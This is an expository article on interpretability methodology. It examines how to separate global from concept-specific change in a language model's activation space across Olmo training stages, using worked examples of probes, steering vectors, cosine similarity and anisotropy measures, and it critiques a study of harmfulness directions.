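# Telling global from concept-specific change in a model's representations across training stages

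## Training stages, internal representations and the two explanations

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, and many of the concepts it works with correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. For example, there are directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones and true statements from false ones. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, find and track these directions, and sometimes manipulate them to change what the model writes. The directions also move during training, often sharply when one kind of training gives way to the next. When a direction moves, the model may have learned something about that concept, or training may have shifted, stretched or rotated the entire space that all concepts share without teaching the model anything specific about that concept. These two kinds of change can look identical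 on a plot of a single concept.

### What changes between training stages

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and settings. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a good example because the institute published the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages of base training. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over nearly six trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and the like. Mid-training keeps that task and switches to a smaller mix heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension brings in long documents. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the settings were these:

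| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Learning rate at its peak | 0.0003 | 0.000207 | 0.000207 |
| Learning rate at the end | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 steps | none | 200 steps |
| Tokens per batch | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Sequence length | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |

Post-training follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model generate its own answers and rewards those that pass a check.

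Every boundary in the table changes more than one thing. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and mid-training starts at about seven times the rate at which pretraining ended, with no warm-up. Mid-training also uses new data and half the batch size. Long-context extension changes the data again and makes the sequences eight times longer. DPO and reinforcement learning replace the objective.

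The names of the stages can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix, so the model trains on both before SFT. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe the previous generation, in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero during the same stage that introduced the new data. Both changes could therefore have affected a direction that moved in that stage. They also ran the stage three times for the 7B model, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights, so no single run produced the weights of the finished base model.

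Differences in prompt format can also confound the comparison. Chat data usually comes wrapped in a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. A researcher who feeds templated prompts to the late checkpoints and bare text to the early ones changes the input along with the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the mid-training and post-training of OLMo 2 1B to study whether one can tell from a model which documents it was trained on. They avoided this problem by scoring raw document text, without a template, at every stage.

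### Activations, directions, probes and steering

For each token, each layer of the model produces an activation, which is a vector of numbers. In OLMo 2 7B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). As an example with two entries instead of 4,096, suppose a token enters a layer as (1, 0). The attention part adds (0.5, 1), the feed-forward part adds (0, 1), and (1.5, 2) goes on to the next layer.

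Later layers use what earlier layers write to the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces features that some layers write into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read out. This matters because the stream's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If training rotated the whole stream and adjusted every layer's weights to match, the output could stay nearly the same, though normalization inside the layers hinders an exact match.

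Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) score 24/25, or 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, so (40, 30) and (3, 4) also score 0.96. But adding the same vector to both can change it. For example, adding (3, 3) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which raises the score from 0 to 0.96. Real activations often have a large shared component like this, which is one form of anisotropy, and it can make unrelated inputs look similar.

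Researchers usually compute a concept direction as a difference of means. Suppose three harmful prompts have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), with mean (4, 1), and three harmless prompts have activations (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The harmfulness direction is then (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0).

A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. With (3, 0) as the weights, the harmful prompts score 9, 12 and 15 and the harmless ones 3, 0 and 6, so any cut-off between 6 and 9 separates the two groups. More often, researchers fit the weights and the cut-off to labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word.

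AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. A method with a respectable AUROC can still classify individual cases poorly. The top-ranked simple test that Banaei and colleagues ran had an AUROC of 0.767 for distinguishing documents the model had trained on from those it had not, but with one cut-off for all sources it caught only 3.8% of the trained-on documents at a 1% false-alarm rate.

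A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds, scaled by some multiple, to a model's activations while it generates text. For example, adding twice (3, 0) to (1, 1) gives (7, 1), which is far out on the harmful side. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction does more than correlate with the concept. Maruyama and Pace use the same vector as both a probe and a steering vector in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*.

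### A moved direction: two explanations and a mixture

Suppose a model has a direction for harmfulness, (1, 0), and one for French text, (0, 1). After the next training stage, a researcher computes both directions again.

On the global explanation, training changed the whole space. Suppose it rotated the plane by 90 degrees, so that harmfulness now lies along (0, 1) and French along (−1, 0). The angle between them is unchanged, even though the cosine similarity between harmfulness and its earlier direction is 0. That similarity, taken alone, could suggest that the model had discarded the concept and learned it again from scratch.

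On the concept-specific explanation, training changed the model's representation of harmfulness but not those of other concepts. For example, if a third axis represents the asker's apparent intent, the harmfulness vector might move from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) while the French vector stays at (0, 1, 0). The old and new harmfulness vectors would then have a cosine similarity of 0.71. In this case, SFT may have taught the model to consider intent when it judges a request.

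A global change can alter the directions of some concepts and leave others unchanged, so uneven movement doesn't show that a change is concept-specific. For example, stretching the first axis of a plane to three times its length doesn't change the direction of a concept at (1, 0), but it moves a concept at (1, 1) to (3, 1), turning its direction by about 27 degrees.

A change to the whole space can also consist of what the model learned. Suppose the third axis now represents cake baking, and developers fine-tune the model on documents about cakes. Afterwards, every activation has gained 2 on that axis, including activations on text about tax law. The change is global because it affects every activation, but it is also along the axis for the concept the model was trained on.

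*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. The team ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages still reflected the fine-tuning material. When the team added one back as a steering vector, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a method for baking a cake. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

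Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reach a similar result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices. In many of the cases they examined, the fine-tuning amounted to adding one constant vector that pushed the model toward a general concept. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise reduces a LoRA's effect to one main direction per layer and uses it to steer the model.

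The standard tools handle the mixed case poorly. A constant added to every activation cancels out of a difference of means, so the concept directions don't move, and a researcher who subtracts the shared shift as a nuisance discards what the model learned. It is less clear how common this is outside narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning* suggests that the effect is a form of overfitting to uniform data, and reports that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning set mostly removed it. Ordinary SFT, with its broad mix of tasks, may show much less of it.

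A change can also be shared by a family of related concepts without extending to the whole representation space. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* tracks the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses through post-training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse, rather than from a separate change in each value.

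### Probing across checkpoints and its assumption

Saphra and Lopez probed LSTMs, an earlier kind of network, during training in 2018 and 2019. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, extended the method to transformers. They pretrained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, for a million steps and fitted linear probes along the way. Scores for parts of speech rose sharply in the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off. Scores for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly, which they took as a sign that some of the information was "dwindling". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, probed about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa and found that 97% of the gain on one suite of linguistic probes came within the first 20% of training, while facts and common sense took longer. They cautioned that probes are not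 an absolute measure of knowledge, and compared theirs with baselines such as probes on random vectors. Still, both studies treat a change in probe score as a change in what the model has learned. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, point out that nobody has independently validated this inference.

However, a probe's score depends on whether the researcher refits the probe. After the quarter turn above, an old probe does no better than guessing, while a newly fitted one works perfectly. Accuracy can also stay flat while the representation changes. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B for morally loaded language. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000. The amount of random noise the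 probes could tolerate kept changing, which looked like learning that didn't show up in accuracy. But most of that later change disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, so it had largely reflected a change in the activations' scale.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of a probe for truth on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of pretraining, and then to 0.105 at the end of mid-training. Mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining but cut the error by about 30%. The error curve for truth alone can't show whether the model learned more about truth in that stage or the whole representation space became easier for any linear probe to use.

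### The order of a careful study

The first step is to keep the inputs the same across checkpoints. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) compares seven Olmo 3 checkpoints and eleven from Apertus, another open model, using the same examples, prompts, tokenization, numerical precision and method of pooling token activations into one vector.

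The researcher next measures change in the whole space, before looking at any single concept. One common measure is effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the activations use, which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks through three phases of pretraining. The researcher then estimates the shift, scaling and rotation that best map one checkpoint's activations onto the next checkpoint's, and removes them. The removed part also needs inspection because of the mixed case.

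The researcher then has to compare the concept's remaining movement with that of control concepts, which are unrelated concepts measured in the same way. Banaei and colleagues' work on document likelihoods shows how much a missing control can distort a result. Adding an arXiv paper to the training data raised its log-likelihood by 0.0232 nats per token more than that of a matched held-out paper. But the held-out papers themselves gained 0.0421 nats per token, just from the model's training on other arXiv papers. Without them as a control, most of the apparent effect of training on a document would have come from training on similar documents.

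If a concept still stands out, researchers can use crosscoders (sparse dictionaries trained on several checkpoints at once) to follow the individual features behind it, and use the gradients of the loss to check whether training is acting on the concept's directions in particular. The last step, which takes the most compute, is to train copies of the model from one checkpoint, varying only the data, only the learning rate, or only the optimizer.

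## Harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B

In June 2026, Maruyama and Pace published a study that follows seven kinds of harmfulness through the whole training of Olmo 3 7B. The directions for all seven turned at the same points in training, and Maruyama and Pace concluded that the change was mostly global. They present the work as exploratory and acknowledge many of its weaknesses. Because of the study's design, the fact that the directions moved together is weaker evidence than it seems that the whole space moved.

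### Checkpoints, prompts and directions

The 39 checkpoints are spaced unevenly:

| Stage | Checkpoints | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | steps 0 to 9,000, every 1,000 | 10 |
| Pretraining | steps 10,000 to 90,000, every 10,000 | 9 |
| Pretraining | steps 100,000 to 900,000, every 100,000 | 9 |
| Mid-training | steps 1,000 to 40,000, about every 10,000 | 5 |
| Long-context extension | steps 1,000 and 10,000 | 2 |
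| Finished models | base, SFT, DPO and Instruct | 4 |

The first ten checkpoints cover less than 1% of pretraining. The last pretraining checkpoint is from step 900,000, but pretraining ran to step 1,413,814, the source of the checkpoint Reblitz-Richardson used when also probing this model. The checkpoints therefore miss about the last 514,000 steps of pretraining, or some 2.2 trillion tokens.

The amount of training between the base and SFT checkpoints is less clear, and Maruyama and Pace say they don't know it. Ettinger and colleagues began the Instruct model's SFT from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the SFT checkpoint in the study belongs to the Instruct line, as the order SFT, DPO, Instruct suggests, two fine-tuning runs separate it from the base model.

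The harmful prompts come from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset that sorts question-answer pairs into 14 kinds of harm. Maruyama and Pace kept the seven most common: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they computed a direction from 1,000 prompts and tested it on about 150. They also built a "general harm" category drawn equally from all seven. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and stay the same at every checkpoint.

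At each checkpoint, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each category, from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, which they call centroids. All the activations come from layer 15, because the general-harm direction had its highest AUROC there in the finished Instruct model. Using the same layer throughout keeps the comparison consistent, although the best layer at the end of training may not be the best one at step 1,000.

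### How the directions moved

Maruyama and Pace computed the cosine similarity between the general-harm directions at every pair of checkpoints. Similarity fell as checkpoints got farther apart in training, slowly within three blocks and steeply between them. The first block covers early and middle pretraining, the second runs from late pretraining to the base model, and the third contains SFT, DPO and Instruct. The largest shift came between base and SFT, and it persisted through DPO and the final model. Each of the seven categories showed nearly the same pattern.

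Uneven sampling could produce blocks like these, since a direction has more time to turn over a longer gap. Maruyama and Pace reply that the block boundaries fall inside evenly spaced groups of checkpoints, not where the spacing changes. The 514,000-step gap lies inside the second block, which also supports their argument, since a long gap evidently doesn't create a boundary by itself. They concede that this argument doesn't apply to the shift from base to SFT.

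The relations between the categories changed much less. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in roughly the first 1,000 steps and then stayed almost flat. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, and financial crime and drug abuse were often close too. Discrimination and hate speech were farther away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. The main exception to this stability came at SFT, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm.

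Comparing the categories with each other at six checkpoints gave a similar grouping. Some of that grouping was already there at step 0, when the weights were random, so that part must come from the prompts, for example from words that several categories share.

The centroids for all seven categories and for the harmless prompts also moved at the same points in training. Maruyama and Pace measured how far each centroid drifted between neighbouring checkpoints and found a large spike at the start, several smaller ones later, and little movement in between. In an earlier draft, they noted that the interval from step 100,000 to step 200,000 is much longer than the earlier ones and could exaggerate a spike, but they argued that spikes shared by every class were probably real. That doesn't follow, because a long interval gives every centroid more time to move and would produce a spike in every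 class.

The clusters of activations also tightened. The average squared distance from a prompt's activation to its centroid fell by several orders of magnitude for both harmful and harmless prompts, mostly in early and middle pretraining. The directions lengthened early, then shortened, and their lengths had mostly settled by about step 100,000 to 200,000, with only minor changes when later stages began. Maruyama and Pace infer that early training sets the lengths and that later changes are "increasingly rotational". But a direction can also turn by gaining a new component, without any rotation of the space.

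### High AUROC in an untrained model

On held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, AUROC started at about 0.9 or higher and stayed near the maximum of 1 for the rest of training. It should have started near 0.5, because an untrained model can't recognize a harmful request.

The likely cause is vocabulary, which can produce this result without any understanding of violence. Even with random weights, each token has its own vector, and part of that vector remains in the residual stream. Suppose half of the violence prompts contain the word "kill" and none of the Alpaca prompts do. The violence centroid then includes some of the vector for "kill", and so does the direction, so any test prompt with that word scores higher.

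Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in finished models. Their probes told malicious prompts from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. They also replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In one test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B still classified 79% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When they changed the phrasing too, the figure fell to 4%. The 79% and 4% are error rates at a fixed cut-off, so they don't translate directly into AUROC, but they show how much a probe can depend on the form of a request.

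Maruyama and Pace borrowed some of these test sets and made one of their own. The results early in training were as follows, with some of the values taken from their earlier draft:

| Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC early in training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | about 0.9 or higher |
| BeaverTails, reworded by a language model | Alpaca, reworded | about 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
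| MaliciousInstruct, a separate collection | several other datasets | unexpectedly high at some checkpoints |
| AdvBench and HarmBench, two more collections | cleaned copies with the same structure | about 0.5 to 0.7 at step 0 |
| AdvBench and HarmBench | cleaned copies with new phrasing | high again |

The cleaned copies give the fairest test, because their harmful and harmless prompts share the same sentence structure. AUROC on them started near chance and rose fairly steadily, which is the best evidence in the study that the model learned something about harmful content. The probe may still be relying only on word associations, though, such as "bomb" being related to weapons and "bread" not. On the copies with new phrasing, the two classes differed in form again, and the early scores went back up.

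The reworded BeaverTails set is less reliable. For the harmful prompts, Maruyama and Pace asked the language model for rare synonyms, clinical terms or obscure slang, with the same average length and punctuation as the training prompts. For the harmless prompts, they asked for uncommon or formal wording and set no rule for length or punctuation. The rewriting may so have added new differences between the classes while removing old ones, which may partly explain why scores for violence and privacy stayed near the ceiling even in the untrained model. Maruyama and Pace don't know why scores on this set jumped at particular checkpoints, such as steps 80,000 and 200,000 and the starts of mid-training and long-context extension.

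In another check, they randomly shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the training prompts, computed a direction from the shuffled groups, and tested it against the true labels. The average AUROC over 20 repetitions was 0.512, close to chance. But the spread between repetitions grew considerably late in training, so a single run could score very high or very low.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all activations lie along one line, with the harmful prompts at one end and the harmless prompts at the other. Two randomly labeled groups will almost never have the same average, so the difference between their averages points toward one end or the other. The AUROC is then 1 or 0, and its average over many runs is still 0.5. Late checkpoints seem somewhat similar, because much of the variation between these prompts lies along a few axes that also separate the classes. A high AUROC is therefore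 weaker evidence at a late checkpoint than at an early one, and a researcher should compare it with the whole range of random-label scores rather than with their average.

### Steering with directions from earlier checkpoints

Maruyama and Pace also multiplied directions from six checkpoints by ±1, ±1.5 or ±2 and added them to the Instruct model's activations. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, a normal answer or incoherent. Half of the test questions were harmful and half were harmless, and the Instruct model refused about 31% of all the questions without steering.

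Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent. The length of the vectors doesn't fully explain this, since they still didn't control refusals reliably after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest but predictable effects at small multiples. Those from SFT, DPO and Instruct worked much better, and even a small positive multiple could raise refusals sharply.

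Positive steering sometimes produced almost total refusal, whereas negative steering lowered the refusal rate only modestly. This is partly because a rate of 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Maruyama and Pace also suggest that harmfulness is only one of the reasons a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this with steering evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal directions, and finds that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless but still refuse it. A change in refusals is therefore an indirect measure of whether a vector represents harmfulness.

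### From synchronized curves to a global change

Maruyama and Pace argue that if each kind of harmfulness were developing separately, the seven curves should differ. The curves were nearly identical, so they conclude that the change was "driven by global training dynamics rather than concept-specific semantic evolution". This argument is weakened because the seven categories are hardly independent. They are all kinds of harmful request, and *BeaverTails* notes that the categories aren't exclusive and that violence and non-violent unethical behaviour are notably correlated. The study also subtracts the same kind of harmless prompts from every category.

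For example, suppose that each category's direction consists of a shared part of length 3 and an own part of length 1, at right angles to it. Violence is at (3, 1, 0) and privacy at (3, −1, 0), where the first axis is the shared one. Now the shared part turns by 90 degrees, onto the third axis, and nothing else changes. Violence moves to (0, 1, 3) and privacy to (0, −1, 3). The cosine similarity between violence and its own past is

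(3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 1/10 = 0.1,

and privacy gets the same result. The similarity between the two categories is 0.8 both before and after.

If seven categories were built this way, all seven curves would drop to 0.1 together while the relations between the categories stayed the same. This closely resembles what Maruyama and Pace observed. But only the shared component would have moved, and a direction for French text might not have moved at all. The shared component could be a general notion of harmfulness, in which case the change would be specific to the concept under study, or it could be a difference in style between BeaverTails and Alpaca.

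The shared reference class makes this worse because the directions can change even if the harmful centroids don't move. For example, the harmless centroid might start at (0, 0, 0), with the violence and privacy centroids at (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). If training moves only the harmless centroid, to (3, 0, −3), the new directions are (0, 1, 3) and (0, −1, 3), the same as in the previous example. A change in how the model represents everyday instructions would look like a simultaneous change in seven kinds of harm. *Harmfulness Score vs Deviation*, the study's interactive page, makes this easy to overlook because its main plot fixes the harmless centroid at the origin.

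This is a realistic concern for the shift at SFT, since that stage trains the model on many ordinary instructions. It also trains the model on harmful ones. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts (5%) in the Instruct SFT mix that Ettinger and colleagues describe come from safety datasets. So this shift, the largest in the study, has at least three possible causes: a change to the whole space, to harmfulness in general, or to the harmless reference.

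Some of the evidence favours a global change. The harmful centroids drifted along with the harmless one, so the toy case in which only the harmless centroid moves is too simple. The clusters of Alpaca prompts, which have little to do with harm, tightened in the same way and at the same time as the harmful clusters. That early compression is therefore hard to explain as something the model learned about harmfulness.

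However, neither finding explains why the directions turned. A shift shared by every centroid makes all the drift curves spike but cancels out of the directions, and shrinking the whole space evenly doesn't change their angles. The study therefore has good evidence of global changes in scale, and probably in position, but the three blocks in the cosine matrix reflect changes in angle.

Other findings count against the simplest kind of global change, a rotation, shift and even rescaling of the whole space. That would preserve the angles between all the directions, but at SFT the privacy and hate speech directions moved closer to the general harm direction. Maruyama and Pace suggest that SFT selectively reshaped these categories, though an uneven stretch of the whole space could also have changed these angles.

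A shift in the reference class could also change the similarity. Suppose the harmless centroid is at the origin, general harm is at (4, 0) and privacy is at (2, 2), which gives a similarity of 0.71. If the harmless centroid moves four units back along the first axis, the directions become (8, 0) and (6, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.95 even though the privacy centroid hasn't moved. But this shift would also roughly double the lengths of the directions, whereas the measured lengths changed only slightly at stage boundaries. The reference class may therefore explain part of the movement, but probably not a large part.

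The cross-checkpoint tests also put a limit on how much the space could have rotated. Maruyama and Pace used directions from one checkpoint to classify activations at others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked through pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward kept working, even after SFT, and directions from the post-trained models worked on checkpoints back to about step 80,000.

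The later pretraining directions still separated the classes after SFT, and some could steer the Instruct model. If SFT had scrambled the coordinates of the whole space, these old directions would have worked no better than random ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in size. The results fit a small rotation, or directions that kept their old component and gained a new one. For example, a direction that goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to its old version, yet the old version can still separate the classes. The classification evidence is limited because word choice alone can produce a high score on the BeaverTails and Alpaca test set. Even the direction from the untrained model scored well at late checkpoints.

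Maruyama and Pace also computed a direction for one concept that isn't a kind of harm, truthfulness, using a dataset of statements about cities, again at layer 15. Its AUROC started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining, without the dips that appeared in several of the harmfulness curves. If those dips came from the training stages alone, the truthfulness curve should have had them too. They think the datasets are the more likely reason for the difference, since the statements about cities may offer fewer shortcuts. The argument from synchrony depends on whether the truthfulness direction turned sharply at SFT, as the harmfulness directions did, but the comparison covers only AUROC and doesn't show this.

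The seven harmfulness directions can't show by themselves whether the shift at SFT is mainly a rotation of the whole space, or whether a single map from one checkpoint to another could account for most of the change. If the lengths of a set of vectors and the angles between them stay the same, some rotation maps the old set exactly onto the new one. Such a rotation exists even in the example above, where only the harmless centroid moved. A fair test would fit the map on unrelated text and then check whether it predicts the harmfulness directions at the second checkpoint.

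## Measuring the whole representation space first

Before fitting any map between two checkpoints, a researcher should measure how the representation space as a whole changed. This requires a fixed sample of ordinary text but no concept labels. At several layers of every checkpoint, the researcher records the mean activation, the typical length of an activation, the average cosine similarity between unrelated inputs, the largest individual coordinates, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the space's main axes. All five measurements are needed because each is unaffected by some important changes.

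### Average cosine and the shared mean

A common measure of anisotropy, which Ethayarajh defined in 2019, is the average cosine similarity over n random pairs of activations x and y:

A = (1/n) Σ (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A value near 0 means that the representations of unrelated inputs point in unrelated directions, and a value near 1 means that they all point in nearly the same direction.

How much a shared vector raises this number depends on its length. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector m and a part of its own with length 1. Suppose also that these individual parts are at right angles to m and to each other, which is nearly true of random directions in thousands of dimensions. The product of two activations is then ‖m‖², and each has a squared length of ‖m‖² + 1, so

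cosine = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + 1).

The average cosine is 0.5 when m has length 1 and 0.9 when m grows to length 3. The space now looks like a narrow cone, but nothing that distinguishes one input from another has changed.

The shared vector cancels in a difference of means, since (m + a) − (m + b) = a − b whatever the length of m. A jump in average cosine at the start of SFT therefore doesn't explain why a concept direction turned at the same point. The cancellation requires m to be the same in both groups. If m grows to length 3 on harmless prompts but only to 2.8 on harmful ones, the concept direction keeps a component of length 0.2 along m.

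Average cosine similarity also misses some severe kinds of anisotropy. Suppose all activations lie on one line through the origin, half of them at +1 and half at −1. Half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half −1, so the average is about 0, even though the activations use only one dimension.

### Effective rank and the decay exponent

The covariance eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … do register this. RankMe, a form of effective rank, first turns each eigenvalue into a share of the total variance and then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

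RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Four equal eigenvalues give a RankMe of 4. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variance lies along one axis.

Papers compute RankMe in different ways. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* uses the formula above. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *RankMe*, for models trained on images, and used the singular values of the data matrix. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, which gives the small axes more weight and raises the score in the same example from about 1.2 to 2.2. Garrido and colleagues also advise using RankMe only to compare different runs of one method.

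Sample size also limits RankMe. A thousand activations can vary along at most 999 axes, so in a space with 4,096 dimensions RankMe stays below 1,000 however evenly the model uses the space. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 samples.

The decay exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall, on the assumption that they follow a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

To estimate α, a researcher plots the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank and fits a straight line, whose slope is −α. With α = 1, the first four eigenvalues are in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and RankMe computed on those four alone is about 3.5. With α = 2, the ratio is 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and RankMe is about 2.4. Unlike RankMe, α doesn't depend on how many dimensions the model has, which helps when comparing models of different widths.

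The weakness of α is its reliance on a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that its assumptions fail when representations collapse onto a few dimensions. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) shows that the eigenvalues of several language models drop steeply, then form a long tail of small, nearly constant values. No single slope fits both parts, so the estimate of α depends on which eigenvalues go into the fit.

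Zang and colleagues measure anisotropy by the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is very sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues. They also add a small constant to every eigenvalue to keep the calculation stable. If the sample has fewer activations than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue equals that constant.

RankMe and α don't depend on which directions carry the variance. Two checkpoints can have identical spectra even if the main axis separates code from prose in one and English from French in the other. Variance is also not a good guide to which directions matter for performance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry* reports that OLMo 2 7B scored 0.970 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Removing the ten directions with the most variance only lowered the score to 0.966, whereas keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155. If RankMe falls because variance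 has grown along a few top axes, the model may still perform just as well.

### Outlier dimensions

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so a researcher can calculate each one's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations each have 768 coordinates. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the result. XLNet was the extreme case: in two of its layers, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In its final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

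When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that one coordinate, the similarities computed from the rest explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones, and most token pairs that had looked alike no longer did. Yet the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity weren't the ones that changed the models' predictions most when set to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This is sensible for comparing tokens within one checkpoint, but across checkpoints it also erases any growth or shift in the coordinates, so the raw values need recording first.

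Outlier dimensions can also distort concept directions. An outlier with the same value on every prompt cancels out of the difference between group means, but the outliers in these models also varied a lot. Suppose a coordinate unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of 50. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the group means will typically differ on that coordinate by 50 × √(2/1000), or about 2.2, by chance. If the real difference between the groups has length 1, the computed direction points mostly along the outlier. Concepts that share a set of harmless prompts, as in Maruyama and Pace's study, would share part of this error and could appear to move together.

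Newer models differ widely, and their ranking depends on the measure. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared six of them and reported that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, leaving aside the small SmolLM2. The comparison covers the table of input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, and not activations. The factor of 60 refers to the length of the mean vector:

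| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth by average cosine. The earlier formula helps explain why. If all embeddings in a table were about equally long, a mean of length 21.99 and an average cosine of 0.05 would imply individual parts of length about 96. The mean is long because the embeddings are generally long. For SmolLM2, the same calculation gives individual parts of length about 2.4, hardly longer than the mean, so its embeddings do point in similar directions. The length of the mean is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the embeddings.

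### Massive activations and their growth in training

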